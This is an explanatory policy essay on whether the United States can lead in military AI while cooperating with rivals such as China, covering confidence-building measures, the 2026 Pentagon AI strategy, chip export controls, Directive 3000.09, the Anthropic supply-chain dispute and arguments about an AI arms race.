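# Can the United States lead in military AI and still cooperate internationally to reduce its dangers?

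## What would it mean to lead in military AI and cooperate on it at the same time?

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks people once thought needed human intelligence, from logistics to targeting. The United States wants to stay ahead of China and other countries in it, but also has reasons to work with them, because a system that misfires or misleads its operators could start or widen a war that neither side wanted. Shortly before Joe Biden took office, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2021) argued in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* that he could pursue both aims. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what "leading" and "cooperating" mean, and participants in the debate use both words loosely.

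### What military AI covers

Horowitz (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the meaning of "artificial intelligence" keeps changing. Scholars once thought a computer that could win at chess would be intelligent, but when one did, they called it programming. Official terms change too. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called advanced AI "super intelligence" (SI), by which it does not mean AI that surpasses humans.

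*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) applies the term "military AI" to any AI that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use, so a commercial language model becomes military AI when a military headquarters uses it for planning. *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares AI to the internal combustion engine, another general-purpose technology. Any given use of AI might make war more or less likely.

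The US defence department divides command into sensing, making sense and acting. AI mostly helps with the second step, organising incoming information so that a commander can decide faster. Contractors have also built programs that assign tasks to drones and propose a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler note that AI has helped to plan and target strikes in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Even when a person gives the order, automation bias can lead them to trust a machine's output over better evidence or their own judgement.

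The most visible use of military AI is in uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. People steer many of these remotely, but AI lets a vehicle continue its mission after the radio link fails. That is a large part of AI's appeal, but it also means that leaders who agree to a ceasefire may be unable to call the vehicle back, as Horowitz and Scharre point out. Such a vehicle is an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, includes any system in which sensor processing, rather than a person, determines what is hit and exactly when and where. It stresses that these weapons are not a class like landmines or drones. The usual proposed remedy is human control, the requirement that a person decides on a use of force, though governments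 differ on how much this demands.

Early warning is the use with the highest stakes. An algorithm could detect a missile launch in sensor data sooner than a human watch officer, which would give national leaders more time to think. But Horowitz observes that the algorithm would have learned from simulations, since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being hit by them. A false alarm threatens this stability. AI surveillance that worked perfectly might also threaten it, if it could find the submarines and mobile launchers needed for retaliation.

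The dangers of military AI include inadvertent escalation as well as accidents. In an accident, a system does something its operators did not intend, as when a patrol boat misclassifies a trawler and fires on it. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows because one side's deliberate act looks more hostile to the other than it was meant to be. For example, a government might send an autonomous aircraft to watch a disputed reef, and its neighbour might respond by preparing for an attack. The neighbour may not know whether the aircraft's behaviour was accidental or deliberate, because outsiders cannot see whether a human ordered what the machine did.

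### Three ways of being ahead

When American officials promise leadership in military AI, they may mean inventing the technology, controlling its inputs, or fielding it well.

People usually judge who leads by invention, comparing the best models on each side. Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's 2026 trip to Beijing, he puts China eight months behind the United States. That lead is real but can be lost, and McGuire accuses China of trying to close the gap by smuggling chips and by using American models' outputs to copy their abilities.

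The gap is far wider in the inputs, which are mainly advanced chips and the computing power they supply. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and argues that stricter export controls could extend the American lead in models from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. On this view, a country stays ahead in invention by controlling the inputs.

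Good laboratories do not automatically give a country a lead in fielding military AI. Horowitz shows how long a gap can separate an idea from its effective use with the example of Robert Fulton, who offered the British Admiralty a submarine roughly a century before Germany showed what submarines could do in the First World War. A force has to fit new software into its units, its training and its older equipment. Stokes and Remler think the United States is also ahead in fielding AI, since it has used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran while China's military remains untested. But Fujimoto and Benz report that Congress's audit office recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in its joint command network and measure the network's progress.

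All three cases concern relative advantage, which is how far one country is ahead of another rather than how well off each of them is. The two can move in opposite directions. If both sides' drones become less prone to error, both sides are safer, but the country with the worse drones has probably gained more, narrowing the other's lead.

### What cooperation asks of the country in front

Cooperation can cost a leader time, secrets or weapons. How much depends on which kind it chooses.

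Talks are the least demanding form of cooperation. Meetings between academics commit no government to anything, which keeps both their risk and their benefit low. Officers who speak directly to their counterparts can ask what an unfamiliar drone is doing in contested waters. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want US–China talks to stay at about this level, as an exchange of technical practice in which export controls are not up for negotiation. Such talks don't require either side to give up or delay any weapons. They work against the United States if they drift to other subjects, and McGuire suspects that Beijing joins them in the hope of gaining technology it lacks.

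A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. Horowitz and Scharre borrow a broader list from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing on "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting readiness or operations. The last of these is close to arms control. Some measures have greater drawbacks than others. A hotline gives away nothing of military value. Rigorous testing delays a system's entry into service, which is a small drawback in peacetime and a larger one in war. Publishing test methods could help an adversary build more reliable weapons, so Horowitz and Scharre suggest releasing the general procedure and withholding the technical details. They leave open whether a rival's better AI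 or its unsafe AI is the greater threat.

Shared norms go a step further, because they set expectations for how states should behave. The main example is the Political Declaration, a non-binding US-led statement of February 2023 on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed by Horowitz's count. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, are also efforts to build norms. Adopting a norm does not by itself reveal secrets, but there is a risk that one country will take it more seriously than another. If a government cut its spending on a capability because it assumed its rivals were following the norm, a rival that cheated could get ahead. Horowitz and Scharre think this is more likely to happen to democracies, because their bureaucracies tend to make them comply.

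Binding limits are the most demanding form of cooperation for a leading state. Arms control is an agreed limit on what weapons states may build, hold or use, so a leader that signs may give up weapons it would otherwise have had. It must also accept verification, the checking that each state keeps the agreement. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a trade-off, identified by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in which the openness that proves compliance may also show an opponent where to strike. The problem is worse for software. Cold War inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons, as Fujimoto and Benz recall, but no comparable measurement exists for an AI system. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that bans on particular uses are possible if states can define them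 clearly and verify compliance.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomes talks, hotlines and voluntary norms but rejects enforceable limits, on the ground that these put countries that honour them at a disadvantage to those that don't. Many governments disagree, at least about autonomous weapons. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, campaigners count 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. The main venue for discussing one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that the CCW's review conference ended in November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations.

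The ordering is only a rough guide to how much a state gives up. In 2024 Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a statement of principle with no inspectors, but a state that keeps to it gives up the option of automatic retaliation. By contrast, a state might give up nothing by accepting a legally binding rule on how drone ships should behave when they meet, and other navies could see whether a ship obeyed the rule without seeing its code.

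### The argument of January 2021

In 2021, Horowitz and Kahn wanted the Biden administration to reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict through cooperation "while still pursuing US military leadership". Their article is about how armed forces bring AI into their operations, so "leadership" here seems to mean fielding AI more than leading in chips or laboratory research. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they and Casey Mahoney had already argued for confidence-building measures, but said the Cold War versions were unlikely to succeed unless states adapted them to present conditions.

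1. Competition in military AI will continue, whatever governments agree about safety.
2. Accidents and inadvertent escalation would hurt every side, so rivals share an interest in avoiding them.
3. Some measures make accidents and inadvertent escalation less likely without limiting what any side's forces can do.
4. Therefore the United States can pursue leadership in military AI and cooperate on its dangers at the same time.

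Horowitz and Scharre's paper, published the same day, supports each premise most fully. Militaries keep competing because they want to stay ahead of their rivals, or at least not fall behind, and no government will give up a general-purpose technology. This competition need not be an arms race. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre thought that military spending on AI was fairly modest and that militaries were adopting it much as they had adopted computers and networks.

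The shared interest in premise 2 does not require friendship or even much trust. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow each accepted that war might come, but neither wanted it to start by mistake. As for premise 3, armed forces want weapons that work. A military that tests its systems properly before deploying them is less likely to cause an accident and more likely to win, and it can tell a rival that it does this without revealing how the systems perform.

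The conclusion is only that the United States can both lead in military AI and cooperate on it. It is not a prediction that China will cooperate, and Horowitz and Scharre say that confidence-building measures are no panacea. Premise 3 covers only "some measures", so someone who opposes all binding limits could accept it.

Each of the main groups of critics rejects a different premise.

- Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons attack premise 3, because they hold that machines which choose whom to kill are a danger even when they work as designed, so that steps which leave them in service miss the point; "lesser measures simply will not suffice", in the words of Human Rights Watch (2019).
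- Those who distrust talks with China attack premise 2, as McGuire does in arguing that Beijing's fear of falling further behind weighs more in its decisions on AI than dangers it shares with Washington.
- Those who think the race itself is the danger attack premise 1: Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to AI far more capable than people, and that the United States could still avoid provoking such a race.

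## How does the United States pursue leadership in military AI?

The Trump administration treats military AI as a race already under way, though others dispute that the race is inevitable. The Pentagon is trying to get AI to its forces faster, and the Commerce Department is trying to keep the best chips away from China. The limits on American forces' use of AI come mostly from Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

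### The strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued the current strategy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum to senior commanders and officials. In it the Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025, adopts the goals of "Military AI Dominance" and of becoming an "AI-first" force. Hegseth uses "dominance" mostly to mean leading in putting AI into military use. He says American companies already make the world's leading models and the armed forces are ahead in using them, so he wants to extend that lead.

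Seven "pace-setting projects" come first. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technologists to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant concerns deterrence, but Hegseth's one-line description ("dynamic pressure with interpretable results") is too vague to show what it would do. Enterprise Agents automates office work. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. It began in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for jobs such as research and writing documents (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*).

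The memorandum's deadlines are short:

| Time allowed | Hegseth's order |
|---|---|
| 7 days | An office that refuses the Pentagon's chief AI office a set of data must justify the refusal |
| 30 days | Services and commands each name at least three more AI projects to speed up, and an official to lead AI integration |
| 60 days | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI specialists |
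| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, as a main test in buying them |
| 180 days | Contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language |
| Six months | Intended users give a first demonstration of each of the seven projects |

There is also a standing target: the newest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release.

In the memorandum's most direct statement on safety, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He does not define alignment or estimate either risk. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so a poorly aligned system is prone to accidents. The memorandum does not distinguish between GenAI.mil, where a bad draft wastes an hour of someone's time,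 and software that helps to choose targets, where a mistake could kill people or start a fight with another state. Hegseth's comparison is plausible for the first but much less plausible for the second.

Hegseth also counts testing among the "blockers" that cause delay. He wants staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and he creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not found in statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as calling barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This is a problem for the 2021 argument, which relied on armed forces wanting to test their systems properly in their own interest.

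Before a new version of a model enters service, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it for security and compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and of people. The 30-day target would now require them to do all of this within a month.

The memorandum describes allies as a source of capabilities and investment. It contains nothing about agreements with rivals, at least outside its classified annexes.

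### Keeping chips from China

The United States also pursues relative advantage by slowing China down with export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, announced the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They explicitly targeted military AI. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes the bureau's aim of limiting China's ability to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the United States first cut off the chips, then the software and machinery for designing and making them, and finally the components China would need to build such machinery itself.

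In October 2023 the bureau closed some loopholes. It began requiring a licence for advanced chips sold to any buyer whose ultimate parent was in China, wherever the buyer was, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rules by ordering through a subsidiary abroad. In 2025 the bureau stopped enforcing parts of a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that in May 2026 the bureau had to issue guidance restating that the older licence requirement still applied.

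The Trump administration has also loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips. They now decide case by case, provided that the exporter meets several conditions:

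- China and Macau together receive no more than half as many units of the chip as American customers do.
- The sales do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before they leave.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot rent the computing power remotely.

The bureau presented the change as a way to maintain American technological superiority. However, the cap is generous if China makes as little computing power of its own as McGuire estimates. Although sales were allowed, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there. Beijing's policy may be part of the reason. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied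 Chip Export Controls* describes the Chinese government encouraging firms to boycott American chips unless they absolutely need them.

A larger gap was that Chinese companies could use chips they didn't own by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed such third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain still open to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule requiring overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need extra licences,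 because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain these licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The AP reported that the rule took effect immediately, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the date as 19 November.

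The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to it. Trump responded by suggesting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left for Asia on the day the rule came out, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year. His comment was only a guess about Lutnick's motives, and the Commerce Department points out that it opened its investigation in 2024. Still, it suggests that the president weighs good relations with Beijing against leadership in chips, whether or not talks about military safety would require the United States to give anything up.

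### AI in recent campaigns

The public knows much less about what AI does in American operations than about what the Pentagon hopes it will do. Some of the firmest evidence comes from litigation. A federal appeals court stated in April 2026 that the Pentagon began using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to a passage quoted on a law blog in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds that the Pentagon has used versions built for national security work since March 2025, and that by January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with them. The Pentagon may not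 have used them in all the ways the terms allowed.

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small site that follows AI lawsuits, summarises the appeals court's account of Claude's part in the raid. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had told Palantir, a military software contractor, that it was concerned about its technology's role in the raid. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The exchange makes it likely that Claude had some role, but does not establish whether it summarised intelligence, helped to plan the raid or did something else.

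The evidence on Iran is thinner. Stokes and Remler count the campaign there among those in which American forces used AI. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, citing "an active military conflict". But outsiders cannot tell, just because a force used AI and won, whether the AI helped or how often it was wrong. Without that information, nobody outside the government can check Hegseth's claim that delay is the greater risk.

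### The limits the Pentagon sets itself

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, although many people believe it does. An officer who sends a weapon into a defined area for a defined time, knowing how it behaves, may have exercised enough judgment even if the weapon then picks its own target.

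The directive constrains weapons mainly through its review procedure, which generally requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon twice. Before development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They look for realistic testing and a legal review. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions.

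Some weapons do not need this approval. A ship's defences against incoming missiles are exempt if a person supervises them, since the crew may have only seconds to respond. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2023 revision kept the basic standard, clarified the exemptions and created a working group to advise the reviewers. It also tied the directive to the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, during Trump's first term.

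Under those principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two matter most for preventing accidents. A reliable system has a defined purpose and has passed tests for it. A governable system lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch it off. The principles don't specify how much testing is enough or how quickly an operator must be able to intervene.

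Hegseth's memorandum neither names nor repeals the directive or the principles, but it orders the chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new strategy. Because the directive is a policy and not a statute, the review it requires also appears to be something the Barrier Removal Board could waive. Congress has constrained the Pentagon in two ways. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and a separate law requires operational testing of major weapons before full production. Neither would prevent the Pentagon from weakening the review of a small drone.

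In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. With fewer people it may work faster, but it will find it harder to keep up with software that changes every month.

Trump still wants military AI to be dependable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a presidential memorandum under which contracts require models to be reliable, robust beyond expected conditions, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable. Biden relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body, whereas Trump brings the testing in-house. This could in principle be stricter, since a supplier can lose a contract for failing.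 But the department that decides whether a system is good enough is also under orders to move quickly.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to hold the department to limits the company had set on the use of its AI model, Claude. The district court found that Anthropic had obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

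The difference was narrower than it sounds. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon did not want "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, the radio station WFMD reported. But no American law forbids autonomous weapons as such, and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review. "All lawful uses" would therefore have left the limit on these weapons to Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon could revise on its own, whereas changing a contract term would have required Anthropic's consent.

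Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Formal designations followed in early March, along with an order to remove Claude from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

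The Pentagon's case is partly that military decisions belong with elected leaders and their officers, who answer for them, rather than with a company, which does not. The Pentagon is also concerned about depending on a company. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation. By his account, the company's leaders said in a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line, a requirement that a commander could hardly plan around.

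Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei wrote that the company was describing how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing military operations. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also produced evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence.

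Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the district court ruled mostly for Anthropic, holding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused a statute about sabotage by an "adversary". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The court agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but rejected its punishment of Anthropic.

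On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly, a definition that in the majority's view "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic cannot change a model once it is installed, it shapes the next model through training, and the Pentagon will need that model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports her view that the law targets deception and subversion, and that Anthropic's successor will now have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation.

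On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is void and the other remains in force.

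Neither court had to decide whether Claude is fit to control a weapon. The case matters for cooperation because it shows how the administration responds to a limit that it cannot lift on its own. The administration might still accept a limit from another government if it got something in return. Anthropic had little to offer except its product, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

### The size of the American lead

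McGuire's estimate of an eight-month lead in invention compares companies' models, not armies. If the Pentagon took eight months longer than China's forces to put a new model to use, the two militaries would be fighting with equally good software. Hegseth's 30-day target makes sense because slow procurement could use up the American lead. Excluding Anthropic works against the goal of adopting new models quickly. The district court noted that, in the weeks after Trump's ban, parts of the government were discussing or starting work with Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

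The American lead is much larger in inputs such as chips. McGuire estimates that China's output of AI chips is about 2 percent of America's. TrendForce, a market researcher cited by CSIS, projects that Chinese suppliers will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Both figures can be right, because Chinese suppliers' share rises when imports fall, even if the country as a whole has too few chips. As China becomes more self-sufficient, Washington will have less to withhold. Export controls also do more to slow the training of new models than to stop an army from using the ones it has, because training takes far more computing power.

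Fielding is the hardest to measure and probably matters most in a war. American forces, unlike China's, have used AI in real campaigns, and Hegseth counts two decades of combat data as an advantage that no other military can copy. GenAI.mil gives millions of staff access to current models. But access does not make them skilled at using the models, and the memorandum's own criticism of hoarded data and slow approvals suggests that the Pentagon has had trouble adopting what American laboratories produce. Venezuela and Iran were also much weaker opponents than China, which could do far more to jam communications, feed sensors false information and attack the data centres on which American systems depend.

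## Is competition over military AI inevitable?

Horowitz and Kahn assumed in 2021 that competition in military AI would continue whatever governments agreed about safety. Leaders in Washington and Beijing now talk as if its continuation were certain. Trump has said, in connection with China, that "whoever wins AI wins", as Lonergan records in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

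In its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, China's leadership calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". The planners also want to build new kinds of combat forces at scale, and to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent forces and on ways to counter them, according to 中财网's *无人智能成军工装备核心方向 十五五结构性机遇凸显* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. On 30 July 2026 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that the armed forces should "gradually build an intelligent military system", Varma reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026).

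These statements are good evidence that both governments intend to compete, but not that either has to. People who think competition is unavoidable make four arguments, often without distinguishing them: commerce drives the technology, the military gains are too large to forgo, no state can be sure what its rival intends, and nobody could check whether a rival was keeping to a limit.

### Commerce drives the technology

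Armed forces can get most of the AI they use from companies that build it for civilian customers. A government that renounced military AI would therefore still have an industry producing software that its forces could adopt in a crisis.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work. RAND, an American research organisation, published it, and Horowitz was one of its editors. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, point out that software built to manage a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones. Fighters in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time such conversions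 take from months to hours.

This shows that the ingredients of military AI will be widely available, but not what armed forces will do with them. Vaynman and Volpe's own history of rockets shows that governments can make different choices about military and civilian uses of the same technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while their space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground because these could carry more.

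### The military gains look too large to forgo

A military without AI would be at a disadvantage. Trump's remark implies the stronger claim that whoever gets the best AI first wins outright. If that were true, no government could risk coming second.

The RAND contributors disagree about how much a country would gain by winning an AGI race, but most of them take for granted that there is one. The editors are more careful and write "if there is a nation-state AGI race".

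| Contributor | When AGI might arrive (as of 2025) | View of the race | What the first country to reach AGI would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | The danger lies in the long, murky period before AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer | Better forecasts of how a crisis might unfold, most useful if rivals have them too |
| Miles Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Competitors already cut corners on safety and security | A lead that others would soon narrow, partly by theft |
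| James Fearon | No estimate | The prize does not justify panic or intensive arms racing | Advantages on the battlefield, but no safe way to conquer a nuclear power |
| Karl Mueller | Not before the 2030s | A race is under way, but China may not be trying to come first | Unclear, and leaders' beliefs about it matter more than the reality |
| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | The United States, China and others are already racing | No decisive head start, because rivals would follow closely |

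Fearon makes the most detailed case against a winner-takes-all prize. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country would have to destroy the rival's weapons in a single blow or stop nearly all of those fired in return. A disarming strike would mean finding and hitting every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so even a very capable AI could not give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the odds. The defender could add decoys or move its forces at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since a country can deliver a bomb by underwater drone or smuggle it in. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

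AI would still matter in lesser conflicts. Fearon points out that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. These are strong reasons to want military AI, but the gains are a matter of degree, and a country would not lose everything by being a year behind.

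That reassurance only works if leaders believe it. Mueller warns that a government convinced, even wrongly, that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's laboratories or data centres. Mueller therefore advises the leading country against overselling AGI's military benefits, which is more or less what Trump did.

Mueller also doubts that China necessarily wants to be first. Beijing might be content to wait for American companies to make advances, then obtain them through espionage and put them to better use. Rendall and colleagues similarly doubt that China is set on a race. In Mueller's scenario, the two countries would still compete, but over fielding AI rather than inventing it, and rushing to build the next model would do little to help the United States win.

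### No state can be sure what its rival intends

Two countries can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack the other. One arms to protect itself. The other cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so it assumes the worst and arms too. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both spend more and feel less safe, and in a crisis each may decide to strike now rather than face a stronger enemy later. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Kreps takes the idea from a 1978 article by Robert Jervis and applies it to AI.

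Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma worse. Satellites can count missile silos, but progress in AI is harder to observe because it consists largely of code, data and work inside private computing centres. Companies also lead the research, so a foreign government may mistake a commercial decision for state policy. Official statements give officers on both sides reason to expect the worst. Chinese officers can read Hegseth's memorandum on "Military AI Dominance", and American officers can read that Beijing is speeding up work on unmanned forces, although the same passage of the plan also covers defences against them.

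This is the most serious of the four arguments, because it needs no ill will on either side. But the dilemma is stronger in some conditions than in others, and governments can influence several of them:

- **Which side the technology favours.** If defending is easier than attacking, a rival's new weapons are less alarming. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more, since attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.
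- **How a country protects itself.** Mueller notes that a government can make its AI industry harder to attack, for example by spreading it over more sites, without gaining much that threatens anyone else.
- **How much rivals can see.** Kreps thinks published test results, energy use and the scale of computing would let outsiders follow a country's progress without inspecting its code.

Kreps also argues that a faster race would be safer if it were more open, because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. But racing gives each side a reason to hide its work. Kreps concedes that a state that discloses more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage, and the collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely.

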